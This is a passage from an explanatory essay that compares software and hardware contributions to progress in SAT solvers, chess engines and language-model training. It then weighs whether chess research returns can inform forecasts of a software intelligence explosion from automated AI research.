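| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| **Average of old solvers** | **53** | **80** |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| **Average of new solvers** | **94** | **191** |

Fichte and colleagues compared three new solvers on the old machine with three old solvers on the new machine. The new solvers solved 94 formulas on average, and the old solvers 80. Both groups solved 124 if a formula counts as solved when any of the group's three solvers finished it. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware.

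The other two averages show a much larger interaction between software and hardware than any in the chess data. New solvers on the new machine solved 138 more formulas than old solvers on the old one. Changing only the solvers would have added 41 and changing only the machine 27, so about half of the total gain (70 formulas) appeared only when both changed. Software's share is 30% if the solvers change first and 80% if the machine changes first. Averaging the two orders gives 55%, but that average doesn't show how much of the gain required both changes.

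Part of the interaction comes from the choice of formulas. Fichte and colleagues rejected an older collection because a modern solver could solve almost every formula in it within a second. They chose a set that was hard for modern solvers but still solvable, and that solver developers had already used widely for tuning. Both facts favour the new solvers. The number of formulas solved is also a poor measure for dividing credit, because it depends on how many formulas happen to be slightly too hard for a solver.

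Even so, single solvers seem to be adapted to the hardware of their time. MapleSat19 won the 2019 competition and was the best solver on the new machine, but on the old one it solved only four more formulas than Grasp, a program 23 years older. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation, but they suspected MapleSat19's data structures, its policy for learning and restarting, and heavy tuning towards modern hardware. Grasp solved only three more formulas on the new machine than on the old one, despite twenty years of progress in hardware.

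They also tested solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote in a uniform style to illustrate different periods. The shared style makes it easier to separate the value of an idea from the quality of the programming. The older method, DPLL, guesses a value for a variable, works out the consequences and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. Its successor, CDCL, also records the cause of each contradiction to avoid repeating the mistake.

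| Knuth's solver | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| DPLL | 6 | 4 |
| DPLL with preprocessing | 4 | 45 |
| CDCL | 31 | 98 |
| CDCL with preprocessing | 31 | 104 |

Twenty years of hardware progress did not increase the number of formulas plain DPLL solved, but it tripled the number for CDCL. Preprocessing, which simplifies the formula before the search starts, did not help DPLL on the old machine but helped it a lot on the new one, so testing only on the old machine would have missed its benefit.

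### Training compute at fixed accuracy

In the chess matches, testers counted compute during play. Researchers who study algorithmic progress in machine learning mostly count the calculation that developers spend on training a model, usually in floating-point operations (FLOP). Progress means that a new method needs fewer operations to reach the same accuracy. Researchers combine the two in

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

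If a new method needs a fifth of the operations an old one needed, a model trained by the new method with 10²⁴ operations has an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁴ operations.

These studies leave out how long the finished model calculates before it answers, just as a chess match on equal hardware leaves out training. The omission favors language models that write out long chains of reasoning. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that switching to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute on some benchmarks, but each answer takes more computation.

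Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured the training compute needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019, that compute had fallen by a factor of 44, or about 1.7 per year. This resembles Christiano's old-hardware match, in which the new engine only has to reach the old level of play. The study does not measure how far AlexNet's methods would fall short of 2019 accuracy.

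Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a statistical model to a longer record of image classifiers. They divided the credit between algorithms and compute with Shapley values, which average over orders as we did for the four-cell table, and found that the two had contributed about equally. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with an interval from 4 to 25 months.

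The standard reference for language models is *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI and others. It finds that from 2012 to 2023 the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of 2.8 times a year and about 22,000 times in total. Actual training compute grew about 10 million times over roughly the same period. On a logarithmic scale, software therefore supplied about 38% of the growth in effective compute.

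That 38% is not comparable with the software share in chess. Training compute grew largely because companies spent more money, whereas the chess comparisons mostly set one personal computer against a later one. Ten years of Moore's law would have improved hardware by a factor of only about 32, and measured against that alone, software's share would be 74%.

### Improvements that need scale

A single efficiency factor is accurate only if a better method saves the same proportion of compute for small and large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Like Hyatt with Crafty, they began by reverting one component at a time, here in a modern language model, and measuring how much more training the model then needed.

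Most components each gave less than a twofold gain. The separate gains, including the one from replacing an older type of network, multiply to 21.7 times, but all the changes together gave only 7.9 times. In Hyatt's tests, by contrast, the separate losses added up to less than the combined loss.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes. They compared the LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time and carries a memory forward, with the Transformer, introduced in 2017, which processes the words of a passage together. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, and some loss is unavoidable because text is not fully predictable. They set that minimum at 1.9 and fitted the rest to

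loss − 1.9 = *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

where *C* is training compute. The exponent *α* was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the avoidable loss by 19% for the Transformer and by 14% for the LSTM, so the gap widens as models grow.

| Where the comparison is made | Compute the LSTM needs, relative to a Transformer |
|---|---|
| Avoidable loss of 3.4 | 7.9 times |
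| Avoidable loss of 2.5 | 29 times |
| Compute levels of 2017 (extrapolated) | about 77 times |
| Compute levels of 2023 (extrapolated, older sizing rule) | 352 times |

The sizing rule in the last row is for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of it into size. With ten times the compute, their rule makes the model 5.4 times larger and uses 1.9 times as much text. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. The two rules perform similarly at the scales Kaplan tested but differently at larger ones. At the compute levels of 2023, switching to the Chinchilla rule was worth a factor of 3.7 if developers had been following Kaplan's, which is uncertain for many models.

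The gains between 2012 and 2023 multiply to a factor of about 3,360. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale, and all the remaining changes contributed a factor of 2.6. With only 10¹⁶ operations, a tiny amount by current standards, the total might be a factor of 20, which is less than the gain from hardware over ten years.

The adaptation effect in chess looks similar, since the compute ratio between Rebel and Stockfish was also much larger at the new standard of play than at the old one. Most of the language-model components, however, gave about the same saving at every scale, and a Transformer with 2017 components had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern version's. But in chess, even ordinary search improvements such as late move reductions save more with every extra ply.

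As with Rebel, the largest figures are extrapolations. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of at most 29 million parameters, in three days on eight graphics processors. They got their total by extending the curves four or five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves still matching the measurements at 10¹⁶ operations, the total would fall to 485 or rise to 35,860. Better tuning of the LSTM could also narrow the gap, since researchers have put far more effort into learning to scale Transformers.

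The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Suppose developers train ever larger Transformers with one improvement that always halves the compute required. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, these models keep the same twofold advantage, so the rate of progress is zero. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the same models improve by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, even though the developers have added nothing new. A chess tester who keeps a 1995 engine as the reference would have the same problem as machines get faster.

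Other work supports parts of this account. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* summarises an earlier study by a University of Chicago team, which found that developers needed large amounts of compute to develop and confirm the biggest advances. Gundlach's follow-up, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates algorithmic progress at a factor of about 1.6 a year when data and model size are held fixed.

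### Why current estimates differ

Recent estimates of software progress in language models range from about 2 to 60 times a year. Some of the spread comes from noisy data, but the studies also measure different things.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 tests to place 179 models on one scale of capability. They then assumed

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

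where *b* stands for the quality of the methods. The value of *k* plays the same role as the Elo value of a doubling in chess. The larger it is, the more of the historical gain the formula assigns to compute. To estimate it, they looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models, each of which came in several sizes trained by the same recipe.

| Models used to set *k* | *k* | Compute needed falls each year by |
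|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 times |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 times |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times |

Ho and colleagues' central estimate, from the average *k* of 0.168, is a factor of 6 a year, with a full range of 1 to 50. Estimates of software's share in chess were just as sensitive to the assumed value of a doubling. Ho and colleagues also had too little data to test whether *k* changes as methods improve, so their formula treats it as constant and can't capture the effect that Gundlach and colleagues found.

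*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measures how quickly the training compute needed to match a capability falls after someone first reaches it. For each of several scores on a benchmark index, the author plotted the models that had reached that score with the least training compute to date and took the slope of the line. For 2023 to 2025, the median slope is a 16-fold fall in compute per year, and a weighted average gives 57-fold.

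The median is safer to use than the average, which depends heavily on one score level where compute requirements appear to fall 30,000-fold a year. Without that level, the weighted average would be about 25. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, caused the high estimate. The author removed both and still got an average of 44 and a median of 16. The commenter withdrew that objection but maintained that the method overstates progress, partly because developers of later models are more likely to have trained them for the benchmarks.

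Catch-up may also be faster than progress at the frontier because a small model can learn from a larger one's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute, not counting the larger model's own training.

In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviewed these estimates. Its author, Anson Ho, guessed a factor of 10 a year for all stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and warned that the number might change from one day to the next. His guess covers both pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and post-training, the later stages, which include training to reason.

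| Estimate | Times less compute each year | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 1.8 to 2.6 | Selected pre-training methods, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1 to 50 | Mostly pre-training, leading models |
| MIRI | 16 or 57 | 2 to 200, around an overall guess of 20 | Catching up, including post-training, 2023–2025 |
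| Epoch AI | 10 | 2 to 50 | All training, one author's judgement |

The ranges are not equivalent, because the one for Gundlach and colleagues reflects only one source of error, the 25% change in exponents, converted here to a yearly rate. The rows are also not independent, since Ho worked on three of the five estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three other estimates that agree closely, with halving times of 6 to 8 months, but one repeats the 2024 result and another is an informal guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

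Comparisons over short time spans produce absurd rates of progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. The statistical models avoid such results but rely on assumptions of their own. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* treats all developers as equally skilled at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this could distort the estimate in either direction, and that the true rate of growth might be up to nine times slower.

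A simpler comparison keeps training compute equal, as a chess match on matched hardware keeps the machine equal. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) used about as much training compute as GPT-3 (2020) and did much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Epoch AI estimates that training efficiency grew 2 to 5 times a year, based on how scores rise with compute among OpenAI's models. The comparison covers only one pair of models and one test, and gpt-oss-20b may have learned partly from larger models.

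Ho doubted that new algorithms alone could explain a tenfold gain each year. At that rate, the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would have brought a millionfold gain, although the two models have broadly similar designs. He credited much of the gain to better training data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test, and much of the rest to methods that bring gains at large scale. Data probably explains more of the recent progress, because capabilities kept improving in the year before he wrote while training compute grew little.

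## Whether chess is a good guide to progress in AI

A company that wants more chips has to wait for someone to make them, but it can install better software on the chips it already has. Forecasters therefore want to know how far AI could improve through software alone, and Christiano asked for the chess experiments as evidence on that question.

### From better software to faster research

The argument starts by supposing that AI systems can do all the work of AI researchers. Better software would let the same chips run more of these systems, and the larger workforce would then improve the software further. The research organisation Forethought calls a runaway version of this process a software intelligence explosion, and illustrates it with a simple model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

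Suppose the available chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. The next doubling needs more papers, because researchers find the easy ideas first.

| Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes |
|---|---|
| 2, then 6, then 18 | 2, then 3, then 4.5 |
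| 2, then 3, then 4.5 | 2, then 1.5, then 1.1 |

In the first row progress slows, even though the number of researchers keeps doubling. In the second row it speeds up, and the formula reaches infinity after eight months, although physical limits would take effect before then. Progress is constant if each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last.

Chess can help show how much software improves with more research and how quickly the easy ideas run out. It offers almost no evidence about whether better AI would speed up AI research, because a stronger chess engine is no better at writing chess engines.

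### Twenty years of software on a 1995 machine

Christiano drew his main lesson from hippke's comparison of the 1995 champion, Fritz, with Stockfish 8. He wrote that a chess project that came back in time with twenty years of progress could have spent about 50 times less on compute than the leader. He singled this out as relevant to how fast AI would advance once it could do research.

A factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, which take about eleven years if hardware doubles in speed every two years. Twenty years of progress in chess software therefore equalled about eleven years of progress in hardware. Christiano also noted that investment had grown much faster in software than in hardware over the period, which makes the result less impressive.

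On the full 1995 machine, the same software would instead have put the project about 600 to 800 rating points ahead. Which figure matters for AI depends on whether a given amount of extra capability is useful, and Elo points don't measure that.

A project from the future would also already know which ideas work, while researchers limited to 1995 computers would have had to discover them. But those researchers would have written their programs for slow machines, and Stockfish's developers did not. The factor of 50 could therefore overstate or understate what research alone would have achieved.

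### A formula in which software overtakes hardware

Another commenter in the same discussion summarised the chess record in one line:

Elo = log(log(compute)) + time

The time term stands for software that improves at a steady rate, and the commenter deliberately left out all constants. Suppose compute grows exponentially, as *e*^*t*. Its logarithm is then *t*, so Elo is log(*t*) + *t*, and the rate of gain is

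1/*t* + 1

Hardware contributes the 1/*t* term and software contributes the constant 1, so hardware contributes more before *t* = 1 and software contributes more afterwards. A software share measured in one period would then be wrong for any other.

Earlier results give a rough date for the change. Hardware and software contribute equally when doubling the speed adds as many points as software adds in the time it takes hardware to double in speed. On the CCRL lists, software has added about 33 to 40 points a year since 2006. If speed doubles every eighteen months to two years, the two contribute equally when a doubling is worth 50 to 80 points. On Laskos's curve for Houdini 3, a doubling is worth that much between about 5 million and 190 million nodes per move. At three minutes per move, PCs reached those node counts between about 1997 and 2006. The calculation assumes that software improved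 as fast before 2006 as after, and ignores differences in how engines count nodes.

The double logarithm fits only loosely. If compute is counted in nodes per move, it implies that the gain from a doubling roughly halves over the range Laskos tested, but the gain he measured fell from 303 points to 68. The formula also has no upper limit, whereas perfect play sets one in chess. Both errors lead the formula to understate how quickly hardware's contribution shrinks.

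The commenter expected other problems to scale differently from chess, and language models do. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, each tenfold increase in training compute cut a model's avoidable loss by the same proportion. This pattern does not imply that software must eventually overtake hardware.

### Returns to research effort in Stockfish

To put a number on how quickly ideas run out, economists use an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

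growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *A*^(−*β*) × *I*^*λ*

Here *A* is the efficiency of the technology, *I* is the research input and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how much progress speeds up when more research happens at once, and *β* measures how much harder further progress becomes as efficiency rises. Their ratio, *r* = *λ*/*β*, is called the returns to research effort. In the long run, if research input grows by 1% a year, efficiency grows by about *r*% a year.

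The threshold of 1 comes from assuming that AI does all the research. Research input is then proportional to efficiency, because doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting *A* in place of *I* makes the growth rate proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*). This exponent is positive if *r* is above 1, so growth accelerates, while growth slows down if *r* is below 1.

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated *r* for Stockfish between 2013 and 2024. They measured efficiency by converting Elo gains into compute with their exponential formula. They measured research input by the number of tests completed per day on Fishtest, the developers' testing system. They found *λ* = 0.39 and *β* = 0.48, which gives *r* = 0.825 with a standard error of 0.15. If the error is roughly normal, the 90% interval is 0.58 to 1.07.

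Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes this as "weak evidence against 'foom'", or runaway growth. That is fair, since the interval includes 1. Even with *r* below 1, progress could be very fast for a while. Forethought supposes that the first doubling after full automation takes one month. With *r* = 0.825, each later doubling would take 16% longer than the one before under Forethought's formula, which still allows seven doublings, or a 128-fold improvement, in the first year.

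The estimate of *r* depends more on the statistical method than its standard error suggests. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%. Dividing one by the other gives *r* = 2.4, far above the threshold. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho reject this shortcut because it can mislead when efficiency and research input are not yet growing at steady exponential rates. Their full model fits the data significantly better when it lets the number of tests affect progress (*p* = 0.004). But they did not correct for the effect of progress on testing, such as people running more tests when the work looks promising, and they accept that a different model could overturn the finding.

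Errors in converting Elo to compute could also move the result across the threshold, because *r* in Jones's equation is proportional to the logarithm of the efficiency gain. Compared with direct matches, the conversion overstates the compute ratio between Stockfish 3 and 13 and understates the one between Stockfish 14 and 17. Correcting the whole record for the overstatement would lower *r* to about 0.65, while correcting it for the understatement would raise *r* to about 1.3.

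### The missing growth in testing compute

Counting tests gives a test of 5,000 games the same weight as one of 500,000. Detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many games, so tests have probably become larger as the remaining improvements have become smaller. The count also omits the compute used to train Stockfish's networks. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho warn generally that an estimate can miss growth in the compute used for experiments, but they don't correct the Stockfish figure for it.

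A correction would lower *r*, because the same progress would have taken a larger increase in input. The actual growth in total testing compute is unknown, but if it grew as the square of the number of tests, for example, *r* would halve to 0.41.

Someone could instead count programmers. If their number grew more slowly than the number of tests, *r* would be higher, but this would attribute to the programmers progress that also depended on the machines. That is a serious problem for a forecast about automating research, because automation supplies more programmers without supplying more machines, and the effects of the two can't be separated using the Stockfish data.

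### Estimates from other fields

Christiano's case for using chess as a guide to AI does not depend on the two being closely alike. In the discussion under *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, he argued that if doubling research effort doubled performance in several different fields, that would be evidence that neural networks behave similarly. If such returns proved rare, he would be more sceptical of them for neural networks, even if the first few measurements looked good.

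Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho also made estimates for other kinds of software. The interval for Stockfish in this table comes from its standard error.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming (finding the best solution under linear constraints) | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
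| SAT solvers | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

Outside chess, each estimate rests on one average rate of progress and a count of published authors. The SAT estimate is even weaker, because it combines a two-year doubling time for hardware with Fichte and colleagues' general conclusion that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. That conclusion does not give a precise growth rate, since the share they credit to software depends heavily on whether software or hardware is counted first.

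These numbers already influence forecasts. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* draws heavily on Epoch AI's estimates, and so does Forethought, which puts *r* for AI software at 1 to 4 before allowing for fixed hardware. Epoch AI gives Stockfish the most weight because its data are the best, but Forethought gives it less weight than computer vision because chess is further from frontier AI. It is unclear from the evidence which weighting is better, and the choice determines whether the central estimate is above or below 1.

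### Objections to the comparison

A commenter under Christiano's post argued that chess is a biased choice, because only a field that had no single huge breakthrough can have a long, steady record of progress. In some other problems, the commenter said, one paper had cut the compute required by twenty orders of magnitude. Christiano replied that he knew of very few such cases in problems people already cared about, because researchers tend to find big breakthroughs before a problem matters. He conceded that board games attract early work because there is an obvious, simple way to start.

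The rate of progress in chess doesn't look unusual. A fiftyfold saving over twenty years is an improvement of about 22% a year. Forethought cites a study of many families of algorithms in which the median improvement was 28% a year on large problems, although nearly half the families hardly improved. The objection is stronger against using chess to predict sudden jumps. Go had one in 2016, and a forecaster who had studied only chess would probably not have expected it.

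Chess also has fixed rules and an exact score. Christiano thought this mainly made the data cleaner than in image recognition, where researchers kept moving to harder tasks. But an exact score also makes research easier. Fishtest can test whether a change helps an engine win without relying on human judgement, and AI developers often have no equally good test. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) allows for the possibility that AI systems become better at optimising AI research benchmarks without becoming better at a broad range of economically valuable work. A chess engine cannot have this problem, because its whole purpose is to win games.

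The same commenter described chess progress as an accumulation of narrow tricks that would not work elsewhere. Christiano answered that machine learning is also "a slow accumulation of little tricks". He was asking only whether returns to research are similar, so the tricks do not have to work outside chess. The evidence from language models only partly supports his answer, because two large changes, the Transformer and the Chinchilla sizing rule, accounted for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimated.

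Perfect play limits how strong an engine can become, and engines nearing that limit may already have raised the estimate of *β*. If so, *r* could be higher in a field with more room for improvement. Forethought accepts that AI software on fixed hardware must also have a limit, but sees no reason for that limit to lie just above human ability. Chess offers some support for this view, since better software kept making engines stronger for twenty years after PC programs passed the highest human rating.

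Another commenter, who knew Go programs better than chess ones, objected that modern progress comes mainly from training neural networks. KataGo holds a strong amateur rank of 5 dan on a public Go server while running on a single processor core with just one playout per move. Older programs could not reach that rank even on large clusters. The commenter credited the hardware that made the networks practical, because the search methods were already old.

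Christiano replied that this would invalidate the comparison only if neural network research followed different dynamics from other software research, and he had seen no evidence that it did. His reply is reasonable for improvements to network design and training methods, but weaker for data. Before 2020, Stockfish evaluated positions with hand-written rules, so its development involved nothing closely comparable to collecting and filtering training data. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, say that a software explosion would look less likely if most gains turned out to come from better data. The Stockfish versions since 2020, which Christiano wanted to exclude to keep the test clean, are therefore a closer parallel to current AI than Stockfish 8.

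### Whether new algorithms need new hardware

All the software gains in these records came while computers were getting faster. Epoch AI suggests that hardware and software may have improved at similar rates because better machines let researchers explore more complex ideas. Forethought adds that each new scale of hardware may have made new easy ideas available. If so, researchers working on fixed hardware would eventually run out of them.

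Forethought gives several reasons why automated researchers might still make progress on fixed hardware. More efficient software lets them run an experiment of a given size with less compute. They can also run small experiments and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. They could choose experiments more carefully, or work on prompting and other methods that need little training. Even so, Forethought lowers its estimate of *r* from 1–4 to about 0.5–2 when hardware is fixed.

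Stockfish's developers already experiment on a small scale by testing most changes in very fast games first. Better judgement would let them waste fewer games on bad ideas, but they would still need a large number of games to confirm each small gain.

Ho and Whitfill show how much this could matter by splitting research input into compute for experiments, *K*, and labour, *L*:

research input = *K*^*ε* × *L*^(1 − *ε*)

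If automation multiplies labour while compute stays fixed, (1 − *ε*) × *r* has to exceed 1, rather than *r* itself. They estimate *ε* at about two thirds, based on the share of research spending that goes on compute at AI companies. This divides every estimate of *r* by three, which puts all their estimates for AI software below 1. The same value of *ε* would reduce the Stockfish figure to about 0.28, but nobody has measured *ε* for a project that runs on donated machines.

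The formula assumes that labour can always partly replace compute. If research cannot progress without more experiments, no value of *r* would produce a lasting explosion. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. This experiment would be cheap to run in chess, because an experimenter could give developers different amounts of testing time and measure the resulting Elo gains.

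Researchers may also get in each other's way as their numbers grow. The Stockfish value of *λ* implies that ten times as many tests per day would make progress only 2.5 times as fast. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that the difficulty of dividing up work and recombining the results could hold back even millions of automated researchers.

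Cunningham and colleagues combine such effects by multiplying the elasticities around each feedback loop, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. With the Stockfish estimate of *r*, each 1% improvement in software would have to increase effective research effort by more than 1.2% to keep progress accelerating. Running more copies on the same chips adds at most 1%, so the rest would have to come from more capable researchers.

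Their rough calculation suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but are getting stronger. Two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that assesses risks from frontier AI. They are least certain about how more capable models affect the rate of algorithmic progress, and do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.
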